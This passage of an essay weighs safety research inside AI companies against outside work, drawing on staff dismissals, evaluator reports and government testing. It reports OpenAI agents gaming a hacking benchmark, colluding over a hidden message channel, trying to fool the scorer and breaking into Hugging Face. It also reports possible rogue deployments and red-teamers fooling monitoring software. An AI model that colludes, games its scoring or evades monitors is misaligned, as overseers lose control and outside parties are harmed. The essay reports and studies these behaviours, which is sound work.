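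All these explanations could be partly true. An executive who is already worried about public opinion may give way more easily when valuable staff complain too. A source close to the US administration considered the staff's influence real and unwelcome, and told Axios that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI.

The petition *Pacing the Frontier* is weaker evidence of bargaining power, even though more than 1,000 employees signed it. The signatories asked the US government, not their employers, to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI development. An article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026), reports that Anthropic's chief executive also signed and that the official accounts of Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the petition. Because the companies publicly supported the petition, employees had little need to pressure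 them into accepting it.

Meta is a better test because its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, disagreed. Its chief scientist signed the petition, but Zuckerberg published a statement against it the same day, arguing that talk of AI doom and centralised regulation was more dangerous. So a very senior researcher could publicly oppose Zuckerberg but didn't change his mind, at least not that day.

### The dismissals of October 2026

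On 1 October 2026, as reports of Brockman's retreat were spreading, OpenAI said it had dismissed three people for mishandling sensitive information. They were safety researchers Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager on the safety team. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation into how OpenAI's AI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. The company told CBS News that the three had broken "the trust essential to our work" (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026).

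All three had recently posted about the dangers of AI. On 10 September Balesni wrote that AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. The next day Korbak wrote of being unhappy with much of what OpenAI does but very happy to be allowed to say so, and less than three weeks later Korbak no longer had a job.

A week after their dismissals, Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their side in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the independent evaluator that OpenAI had asked to examine the Hugging Face incident. Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI's head of safety said in a meeting that the company no longer trusted Korbak, and that a security guard then walked Korbak out. The reason, which Korbak says OpenAI gave only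 verbally, was how Korbak had communicated with METR, though Korbak wrote that "talking to METR was my job."

Wang says OpenAI's reason was that Wang had accessed an executive's email. According to the letter, the company had granted this access for recruiting, and its IT staff failed to remove it when Wang asked. Wang later opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes. Balesni had been working with people at other companies on commitments to keep advanced models monitorable, which here mostly means that people can read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers and check it for signs of trouble. Balesni says that senior people at OpenAI supported this work and that sensitive details were removed from the material shared with outsiders.

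In the letter, the three also denied that any of them had leaked information to a news site that had reported on a new, harder-to-monitor type of model. They said the leak had damaged their work. They worried that remaining staff would be afraid to speak and that OpenAI might use the dismissals to limit what outside evaluators can see.

OpenAI rejected this account, saying the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct, including several clear violations of its rules on information, but didn't publish the details. Companies have to protect secrets, and three sympathetic accounts from the people dismissed aren't enough to establish whether they broke the rules.

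Outsiders can't tell who is right, but the case shows how vulnerable an individual can be. Shlegeris's ten employees keep their jobs because leaving them alone is easier than firing them. Korbak and Balesni could hardly keep their work within their own team, because their jobs required them to share sensitive information with people outside the company. They say that OpenAI was still developing its rules for the Hugging Face investigation during the work. If so, even someone who tries to follow the rules can break them. If OpenAI is right, safety staff still have to be careful, because they can lose all the access that made their job valuable if they break the rules.

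### What one more person adds

A new hire would have very little of the bargaining power in these cases. Axios described a small group of researchers whom companies can barely replace, and a recent graduate is not among them. According to the dismissed researchers' letter, 394 OpenAI employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*. If they shared the credit for its effects equally, each would get about a quarter of 1%, and famous scientists probably deserve more than that. Still, a large group needs members, and a new employee who helps persuade 20 colleagues to speak up may matter more than one who only signs.

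Some individuals do have disproportionate influence. The letter credits Wang with coining the term "pacing" as the petition uses it, and says that Korbak co-wrote OpenAI's safety strategy. But Wang had already led a team at the UK AI Security Institute, Korbak had worked at Anthropic, and Balesni had been a founding member of the independent evaluator Apollo Research. Their careers suggest that people can build influence outside a company and bring it with them, so it is hard to say how much of theirs came from working at OpenAI.

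The hypothetical company hire in the earlier table had a 0.5 chance of seeing their work used. That may be about right for a monitoring tool that a safety team builds and runs by itself, but it is surely far too high for a recommendation to delay a profitable model. The successes described here changed who ran OpenAI, where its president's money went and perhaps which bills the company supported. None involved staff stopping a company from training or releasing a model on safety grounds.

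Publicity also distorts this evidence. Reporters hear about revolts and dismissals, but seldom about a researcher who persuades a manager to run another month of tests, or one who tries and fails. Most of the well-documented cases come from OpenAI, and other companies may treat their staff better or worse.

How much a safety researcher can change also depends on who else works at the company. In the comments on *Ten people on the inside*, even a defender of its scenario agreed that ten randomly chosen safety researchers probably wouldn't achieve much. At least some of the ten would need unusual drive and political skill. Depending on people's skills, Shlegeris usually advises them against leaving a company that has very few safety staff, but makes an exception for Anthropic, where many people would already try to put reasonable safety measures in place, so one more adds much less. Anthropic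 may still be a good place to do research that other companies can use.

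## Safety research with and without inside access

Redwood Research's work on AI control shows that outsiders can do good safety research, but inside access could still matter for many research questions. A researcher outside a frontier company may lack information about how the company trains its models, access to its newest models, or the computing power for large experiments, though few projects need all three.

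### What insiders know

Shlegeris works outside the companies but talks to their researchers all the time. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* (2026), he compares the private information he would get from a job at a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic with knowing now everything he would otherwise know some number of months later. He estimates how many months ahead he would need to see for the two to be equally useful for helping AI go well. His median guess is 2.5 months, which is close to the median answer from the company staff he has asked.

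The number would probably be higher for most people than for Shlegeris, who hears rumours and whose friends at the companies tell him whatever their employers wouldn't mind him knowing. A student who knows nobody at these companies would learn much more from a job there, though a job at a well-connected non-profit would also close some of the gap. Even employees don't learn everything, because companies hide some projects from most of their staff, and news about rivals reaches employees mainly as gossip. Shlegeris thinks that a technical job at one of these companies closes more than half of the knowledge gap between someone like him and the chief executive.

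He reaches his estimate by comparing what insiders know about safety work, model capabilities, and algorithms, and he considers safety work the most important of the three. Staff know much more about how a company trains a model to behave well, which problems turn up, and what the company does about them. For example, very little is public about character training, which shapes a model's personality and values. How a company combines safety training with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks, might affect whether the model schemes against its developers. Staff can also see how their colleagues react to evidence of trouble. Some employees told Shlegeris that inside information had moderately changed their views on misalignment, while others said it hadn't made much difference.

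Staff at AI companies used to know what models could do long before outsiders did. OpenAI finished the main stage of training GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and kept its first reasoning model, o1, secret for ten months. Competition now pushes companies to release models sooner. Insiders also sometimes misjudge their own products. For example, the public reaction to ChatGPT seems to have surprised everyone who worked on it.

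Shlegeris considers secret algorithms the least important. Open-weight models aren't far behind the best private ones, even though their developers have less computing power and worse data, so the leading companies probably don't have many big secrets. He adds that the open models were probably trained partly on the private models' outputs, which would make the gap in methods larger than it looks. He also knows of no public change in model architecture since the first GPT that matters much for understanding alignment. But there have been exceptions in other areas. OpenAI was at first secretive about using reinforcement learning on a model's written-out reasoning, a technique that turned out to matter a great deal for safety.

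The estimate is Shlegeris's guess, which he says he isn't very sure of, and it averages over very different kinds of research. Someone who studies character training might gain far more than 2.5 months, because a company may never publish the details, while someone who studies whether one AI system can catch another cheating might gain almost nothing.

Shlegeris expects the advantage of inside access to shrink at first, as competition forces companies to release models quickly, and then perhaps to grow a great deal once AI speeds up AI research. A company confident of its lead would feel less pressure to release its best model and could keep it for its own research. Outsiders might also hear less through gossip, and companies might sell more finished products, which reveal less about the underlying model than direct access does. Each month of delay would matter more, because a researcher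 who was two months behind might be studying problems that no longer existed. Regulation or pressure from employees could make companies more open, but Shlegeris thinks extreme openness would take political will that doesn't exist yet.

Outsiders can sometimes infer a lot from one published number. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did in 2021–2024. From this, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated that coding agents alone had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. The calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagreed with the conclusion. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR later saw Anthropic's private data and estimated that the company's models were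 improving about twice as fast as before. Even with that data, the range was wide, from roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR's estimate doesn't confirm Kwa's because it measures how fast models improve, not how much researchers produce.

Information about what happens after a model's release is harder for outside researchers to get. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, point out that companies have records of how millions of people use their models and when the models fail. Outside researchers have to rely on incidents reported in the press and a few collections of old conversations. A researcher who wants to know how often a chatbot encourages users' delusions can hardly find out without the company's help.

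Outsiders can still study users directly. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui et al., 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 about research with human participants. The main obstacles these researchers reported were a lack of time, funding and participants. A university with a grant can overcome these without help from an AI company, although a study of a few hundred volunteers is less likely to detect rare harms than data from millions of users.

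### How far ahead the unreleased models are

Shlegeris deliberately leaves out another advantage of working inside, which is using the newest models for research. In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* included a chart of the company's public and internal models. Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* used the chart to calculate the gap between them on each day from late February to late September. The best internal model was ahead by an average of about 5 points on a capability index, with different ways of counting giving between 4.5 and 5.4.

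The index is Anthropic's version of one that Epoch AI created. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* says Epoch AI's version combines 37 benchmarks, or standard tests. The index uses item response theory, a method from exam scoring that estimates each model's ability and each test's difficulty together. This puts two models on the same scale even if they were given mostly different tests. A simple average of scores would be misleading, because some tests are much harder than others and most models have been given only some of them. Anthropic's version uses hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own, so its scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's.

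The 5-point gap is easier to interpret when converted into time, using the rate at which models gain points on this scale. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of a jump in Anthropic's models in spring 2026, gives a trend of 15.5 points a year, followed by a faster one of 28.8. The gap is equal to 3.9 months of progress at the slower rate and 2.1 months at the faster rate.

So Anthropic's staff were probably using models two to four months ahead of the public ones. This is an average for one company over seven months, and the chart dates each internal model from when most employees could use it, so a small team may have had it earlier. The estimate is close to Shlegeris's 2.5 months, but the two numbers measure different things, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

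Getting access to models a few months earlier doesn't matter for most research. If a method for monitoring agents works on a public model, it will often work on a slightly better one, and researchers can repeat the experiment when the better model comes out. Earlier access matters much more for catching new kinds of bad behaviour quickly, as Labenz pointed out.

The gap may now be growing. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. If Anthropic's internal models kept improving at the faster rate while its public ones stayed the same, the gap would double in about two months. But Anthropic has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, which should slow its internal models' improvement.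 Outsiders can still use new models from other companies.

Other companies might also hold models back. Six days before Amodei's announcement, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most capable internal models. *The Labs 'Live in the Future', and Fear It* (Parekh, 2026) describes a debate inside both companies about whether to restrict future frontier models to internal use, or even whether to train them.

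Brinton proposes allowing companies to use only publicly released models for their own research and development. Outsiders could then study every model that a company used to build the next one. But a company might release a dangerous model just so that its own researchers could use it. Under Amodei's plan, Anthropic's staff will, as an experiment, wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to make AI more capable. They won't have to wait for a public release, so they could still use models that outsiders can't yet study.

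### What outsiders can study

Much safety research doesn't require unreleased models. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) tested how well public models do tasks relevant to AI research. Epoch AI's Firefox test used an open-weight model and produced a worrying result about what criminals could do.

Researchers who need to look inside a model can use one with open weights. They can record what happens in the network as it answers, change parts of it, or train it to behave badly to test a detection method. However, their results may not apply to a larger private model that a different company trained differently.

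Researchers can sometimes simulate parts of a system that they cannot study directly. When the UK AI Security Institute began its research on AI control, no developer had defences in place against its own models. The institute's researchers therefore split into two teams, one to build imitation defences and the other to attack them, according to *Reflections on AISI*, an essay Geoffrey Irving wrote as he prepared to leave the institute in 2026.

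Here is a rough guide to what different questions require:

| Research question | What an outsider needs |
|---|---|
| How well can released models do AI research? | Ordinary customer access and money for testing |
| Can a monitor catch an agent that is misbehaving? | Public or open-weight models |
| How does a model represent a lie internally? | Open weights, if the answer doesn't have to cover the newest models |
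| How does long-term chatbot use affect people? | Participants, or a company's usage records |
| How does a company train its model's character? | Private information |
| Does safety training survive the largest reinforcement-learning runs? | A frontier model's weights and a great deal of computing power |

Some safety research has to happen inside a frontier developer, as work at OpenAI in summer 2026 shows. On 20 July, OpenAI found that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it temporarily shut down the service it used for training. Until 6 August, most of the computing power for reinforcement learning on its Astra-class models, then its newest, went to runs intended to test safety and security improvements, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026). An outsider could have published a good idea for securing a training run but couldn't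 have tested it on these models.

### The cost of computing power

Outsiders can't match the companies' largest experiments, and everyday research is also getting more expensive because researchers now rely on AI agents. By mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI used more than $600 worth of agents a day at customer prices, and the top tenth used more than $7,000 worth. Over 250 working days, $600 a day comes to $150,000, and $7,000 a day comes to $1.75 million. Costs like these are recent. OpenAI found that its researchers' median use of its coding agent, measured by text produced, was 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025.

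OpenAI calculated that its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting each eight hours that an agent ran as a day. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, described this as three days of research output for each day that people work, but an agent can run all day without producing anything useful. People had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. In November OpenAI reported that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). They were much worse at some kinds of difficult programming. The highest daily bill for one researcher had reached $23,000.

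These numbers don't measure how much safety research a dollar buys. OpenAI warns that some steps are hard to automate and will hold back the rest. Anyone can pay for OpenAI's public agents, so a non-profit with money can get much of the same help a few months later. But a university group that can't spend $600 a day on each person may fall behind, mainly because it lacks money rather than access to secrets.

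Some experts think modest budgets can still achieve a lot. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked 53 specialists to rate areas of technical research from a list of 105. The specialists judged whether solving an area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, and whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress. All but one specialist rated at least one area highly on both questions. The top areas included tests for deception and for dangerous biological or cyber capabilities, and methods for monitoring AI agents.

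Eight areas seemed important but not achievable at that price. They involved either protecting the systems that run AI models or understanding in depth how models think. Such work probably needs larger programmes lasting many years, which not every company would fund either.

The survey is weaker evidence than its size suggests. Each specialist rated only a few areas, so most of the top scores are based on three or four ratings each. About nine in ten of those invited didn't take part. The organisers also recruited many participants because they had written important papers on the areas they rated, and people tend to favour funding their own field. The survey ended in March 2025, before agents became a large expense. With nothing set aside for salaries, $10 million would now pay for two years of agents for 33 researchers at $600 a day each, or for fewer than three researchers at $7,000 a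 day each.

O'Brien and colleagues recommend subsidised access to frontier models. This would lower researchers' costs and, if companies agreed to provide new models early, let researchers study them sooner. Researchers still wouldn't learn how a company trained its models.

### Why Irving changed his mind

Irving once believed something close to premise 3. He left DeepMind in December 2023 and joined the UK AI Security Institute as a research director the following April, thinking he was setting aside technical safety research to advise on policy. Most of the safety research he would have wanted to do seemed to fit better inside an AI developer, because of the scale and the deeper access to frontier models.

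In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving calls this "a bad take". He found far more room for independent research than he had realised with his "AI lab blinders on". He still thinks that some research goes most smoothly inside a company, such as work that needs full-scale reinforcement learning or complete access to the internals of the most capable models. But it is wrong to assume that this is the important research.

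Irving thinks people at the companies make this mistake easily. Companies concentrate on the research they are better placed to do than anyone else. Their staff also share certain tastes, and Irving suspects some groupthink. As a result, the companies' safety teams try a fairly narrow range of strategies. Irving isn't at all confident that this range contains one that will work, and thinks independent organisations could try the others.

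This argument is about variety, so it can be true even if the average company project is better than the average outside one. In the earlier formula, company access may raise *v*, the value of the work if someone uses it, but an unusual outside project has a higher *c* because nobody else would have done it. An outsider who copies the companies' work with older models and less computing power gets neither advantage.

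Irving has worked both inside and outside the frontier developers and is criticising his own earlier judgement, which makes his view more credible. He also has reasons to favour it, since he was recruiting for the institute in the same essay and was about to found a non-profit that will do alignment research. He describes the non-profit's plan as a portfolio of bets, none of them very likely to work. The institute also has more access than a typical outsider, since it can test some models before their release. A lone researcher with a laptop might have much less room to contribute than Irving did.

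### Do people use outside research?

Good outside research won't help much if nobody at the companies uses it. Strauss and colleagues compared how often researchers cite work from companies and universities. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six leading American universities. With the help of a language model, they identified 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, 795 from universities and 383 from companies.

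Many papers have authors at several institutions, so Strauss and colleagues divided the credit. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, they credited the company with half the paper and half its citations. Counted this way, company papers on generative AI averaged 78 citations and university papers averaged 22. For safety research alone, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations than any of the six universities. The companies' lead mostly disappears if one counts papers instead of citations, though Google DeepMind still published more safety papers than any of the universities.

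Strauss and colleagues still found a difference in citations after allowing for subject matter. In the most favourable case, about 9% of company papers would be expected to reach the top 1% by citations, compared with at most 1–2% of university papers. This is consistent with access making research better, but successful companies also hire researchers who would write highly cited papers anywhere, and people pay attention to papers about models they use every day.

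A few famous papers greatly affect the citation totals. The data apparently omitted an OpenAI paper on training models to follow instructions, which had about 13,000 citations. Including it would have raised OpenAI's total for all generative AI research from 17,709 to nearly 31,000. Because citations are so uneven, the average is a poor guide to what a typical company researcher achieves.

The comparison also leaves out independent non-profits and government bodies, such as Redwood, METR and the UK AI Security Institute, because they are neither companies nor universities. More than half of the people in the 2025 headcount worked at such organisations, so the study can't show that insiders do better than outsiders in general.

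Citations are a poor measure of how much research gets used, because they mostly record what other researchers mention in their papers. A company engineer who builds a university's idea into a product may never publish anything about it, and companies have reasons to keep their best methods private. Universities may also come up with basic ideas that companies later refine, and the refined versions may get most of the citations. If a researcher moves from a university to Anthropic, some of their later papers are credited to Anthropic even if the main idea came from the university.

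The study does show that companies neglect some subjects. Universities published 53 papers on misinformation and companies published 8, after dividing credit for joint papers. The ratio was more than six to one, compared with a little over two to one for generative AI research as a whole. Strauss and colleagues concluded that only academics were still paying attention to research on ethics and bias.

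### From outside ideas to company practice

Companies' own documents are better evidence than citations that they use outside research. In one of the clearest cases, two rivals measured their progress with their own versions of Epoch AI's capability index (ECI). Anthropic's appeared in 2026 in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, the company's report on that model. OpenAI published results from an "OpenAI ECI" in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* on 18 November 2026.

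In September, OpenAI had already used another Epoch AI tool, a classification of AI research work, to describe what its agents were doing. The classification runs from deciding what to work on, through building and running experiments, to communicating the results. OpenAI found that agents did more of every kind of work in August than in January, but high-level planning was still a tiny part of their output.

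Companies had little reason to resist these ideas, because a good index or classification saves them work, lets them compare themselves with others, and doesn't stop them from doing anything.

When METR evaluated GPT-5 in summer 2025, OpenAI answered the questions on METR's new "assurance checklist". METR reported in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that the answers made it more confident that its test results weren't misleading. The checklist required OpenAI to give an outsider information that the tests alone couldn't provide, but OpenAI could still decide what to do with the model.

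AI control has probably changed how companies work more than any of these tools has. By mid-2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had deployed what Irving calls asynchronous control monitors, which check what AI agents are doing without making them wait for approval. OpenAI extended its monitoring after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July.

It is hard to say how much of this the outsiders caused. The companies have their own control researchers, and agents that attack other companies are a good reason to install monitors. But outsiders worked on the problem before the companies had defences to study, so at least some of the ideas were ready when the companies needed them.

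Anthropic seems to have paid less attention to criticism of its risk reports. METR (2026) concluded in May that the section on automated AI research in the company's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had cited a survey about how people used its model. METR thought the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to provide much evidence about the overall risk. METR also thought the argument didn't account for the possibility of AI speeding up research substantially before automating it completely.

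Anthropic's next report, in August, did discuss how much AI was speeding up its research. In the public version, the company said the work was significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less confident in the private version, where it said it had plausibly passed that point. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

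Three months after METR criticised one reassuring conclusion, Anthropic published another that its private evidence supported only weakly. On 5 November, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended stock-market filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It cited its expectations for future models, so METR's review may have had little influence on the announcement.

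## Working for government monitors and independent evaluators

METR could question Anthropic's public statements about its research because the company let METR's staff read the private version of its report. Independent evaluators and government monitoring bodies see things that most outsiders can't, so the argument for proximity applies to jobs there as well as at the companies. But most of these organisations need a company's permission to examine its models, and few can make a company act on what they find.

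### The three public bodies

Britain's AI Security Institute has no legal power to demand access to a model or block its release. Companies give it access by agreement, sometimes before a model is released. If its testers find something dangerous, they can warn the company, brief ministers and publish their results. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the federal standards agency NIST, works in much the same way. A bad result may embarrass a company or alarm the White House, but the company can still release the model.

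Under the EU's AI Act, the EU AI Office can demand documents from companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models, and it can evaluate a model itself if the documents are insufficient. If it finds a serious risk, the European Commission, which the office belongs to, can tell the company to reduce the risk or to restrict or withdraw the model in Europe. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, which would be about $2 billion for Anthropic at the rate of its third-quarter sales.

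The Act delayed these enforcement powers until August 2026, so the office has had little time to use them. The Act also mainly covers models that companies put on the European market. If a company keeps its best model for its own researchers, the office may have much less to examine.

The 2025 headcount included about 135 people in government safety work. More than half were at the UK institute, leaving fewer than 70 at the American center, at the EU AI Office and in all other governments combined. Official figures are higher. The UK institute has advertised a technical team of more than 100, and the European Commission said in 2025 that its AI Office employed more than 125 people. But the AI Office also promotes AI in European industry and helps to apply the rest of the AI Act, so many of its lawyers, economists and policy staff have little to do with frontier models.

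Government testing has led companies to fix their products. In September 2025, OpenAI described what British and American testers had found. The American center discovered two security holes in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on its user's behalf. An attacker who combined them with a trick for hijacking the agent could take control of the session and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the holes within one business day of learning of them. The UK institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on ways around its safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI changed its software in response to some and retrained the filters that catch dangerous requests in response to others.

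These fixes made the products safer, but OpenAI gave up little to make them and already had a business reason to fix security holes. A much harder test of government testers' influence would be whether a company would hold back a profitable model at their request.

### What Irving found in government

Irving, who worked at two AI companies before joining the UK institute, told 80,000 Hours that the institute put him close to national security staff, who hold some of the information needed to judge how dangerous a model is, and to the officials who write policy. It also let him talk to foreign governments, which sometimes listen only to other governments. When the institute presented its own research abroad alongside work by METR or Apollo Research, officials there paid much more attention than if METR and Apollo had come alone.

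If Irving is right, government staff also help non-profits by passing on their findings. This raises *a* in the earlier formula, the chance that someone uses a piece of work.

Irving's most specific example of influence comes from his first few days in the job, when officials asked him to help word the Seoul Commitments so that the technical details were right. In these commitments, made at a summit in May 2024, leading AI companies promised to publish policies for managing severe risks. A new employee at a frontier company would not usually help write promises that its rivals would also sign. But Irving was already a senior researcher, and the companies signed voluntarily.

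In *Reflections on AISI*, he also says that the institute's tests of Anthropic's Mythos model got a lot of attention in the British government, other governments and elsewhere. He has seen many cases of technical research informing important policy choices, though much of this happens in private. Governments may not have acted on the Mythos results, and outsiders can't check the private cases. Irving told 80,000 Hours that the institute has already strengthened the companies' safeguards. OpenAI's account of the fixes supports this, at least for misuse.

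### The attack on Hugging Face

METR is the best-documented case of an evaluator outside government. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI asked it to examine how the company's agents had come to attack Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the investigators found during six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, was on contract to METR.

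In early July, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through a particular flaw and bring back a "flag", a string of data that proves it got in. Some tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. They found that they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep isolated used this message board to send more than 70,000 messages and files.

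Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they expected the scoring system to check the record of their work and disqualify any agent that hadn't used the intended flaw. So they organised large projects to fool the scorer, and one of these grew into the attack on Hugging Face, which about 700 agents joined. Its main aim seems to have been to learn how the scorer worked. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never switched on that check, so the agents could have just handed in the flags.

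When Wijk and colleagues first visited OpenAI, the company gave them a selection of transcripts, which are records of what agents did and the reasoning they wrote out along the way. The investigators pointed out gaps in their draft reports, so OpenAI invited them back twice and provided more data. They eventually had about 1,300 transcripts, up from about 285, and estimated that these covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

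OpenAI still controlled what they could investigate. It chose the dates, from 26 June to 13 July, and added one of the seven questions. The agreement excluded the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, the unapproved message boards that agents had used in training since May, and the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes. The investigators couldn't question the main unreleased model involved because OpenAI had cut off access to it, including for its own researchers. They also couldn't study how training had produced this behaviour, which someone trying to prevent another attack would probably most want to know.

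The amount of data caused another problem. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (a token is a few characters of text), so the investigators had AI agents do most of the reading. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind roughly 5% of the attackers. The analysis agents made mistakes that the investigators took some time to notice, and one failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour had been malicious and deceptive. Wijk and colleagues found no specific case of their analysis agents lying, but weren't confident that they would have noticed. More time with the same access would have made the findings more reliable.

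### Research acceleration at Anthropic

METR's November assessment of Anthropic took much longer. METR's staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and studied data on computing power, headcount, AI use and test scores for unreleased models. Brinsa reports that they did not request or receive direct access to those models, and that Anthropic could turn down individual requests.

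METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before rests partly on the company's capability index. Scores on the index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they had from March 2024 until then. The 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only uncertainty about each model's score. METR also had to assume how the difficulty of the tests varies. Other assumptions, most of which fitted the data about equally well, gave results from 1.1 to 2.9.

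When METR added models from other developers, the figure fell to 1.4. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which made the later rise look steeper. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change. It guessed that help from AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to set up, but now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

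The interviews and polls also show that working inside a company doesn't guarantee a clear view of it. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work on average. METR treated this as very loose evidence. A researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour may still wait weeks for a training run, and the experiment may prove useless. Anthropic's staff disagreed on how much of the acceleration came from AI, and METR's team wasn't unanimous about its main estimate.

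Readers can't check much of this. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR kept the right to tell readers where a redaction mattered, and published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. METR said readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them for the same reason.

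### Why the evidence matters

Readers could examine much more of the investigation at OpenAI. OpenAI limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to 30 and removed some details of how it had trained the main model. But except where the report says otherwise, it removed nothing else important to the conclusions. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, tells careful readers of the report that "your interpretation of what it means is about as good as mine."

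Cotra, writing in a personal capacity, thinks people talk too much about having evaluators verify companies' safety claims. Most of these claims are too vague to prove or disprove, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control. In Cotra's view, the field most needs far more concrete evidence, which evaluators can help to produce by investigating as scientists do. If they publish this evidence, outside researchers can form their own opinions and tell a tough evaluator from a friendly one.

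Cotra also argues that publication is the main way companies learn how their rivals handle safety, because law and social pressure make private sharing difficult. This conflicts with Anthropic's reason for its redactions. A detailed account of how a company trains its models could help a rival make its own models safer or more capable, and sometimes the same paragraph might do both.

The subject of the investigation probably explains much of the difference between the two reports. OpenAI could publish much about how its agents had misbehaved without revealing how to build better ones. METR was studying the speed of research at Anthropic, so the best evidence was also the information competitors would most want. If this is the reason, evaluators may have the most trouble publishing evidence on automated AI research, where METR thinks the companies' own staff are also unsure what is happening.

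### Closeness without a company job

METR's work shows that people can get quite close to frontier development without joining a company. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a METR team "employee-like access". METR staff had already studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), while an employee of any one of these companies would have had difficulty seeing inside the other three.

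METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the conclusion of that comparison, which was that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. They couldn't have hidden a large one from a company actively looking for it. METR warned in May that this would change as models improved.

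As part of the same work, a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI agent, and managed to disable or fool the company's monitoring software with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes, which correspond to the reasoning a model writes out. That is fairly reassuring about current models, and it shows how much the monitoring depends on being able to read their reasoning. In October, a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee did a similar three-week test at OpenAI and found several new weaknesses, according to METR's *Updates*.

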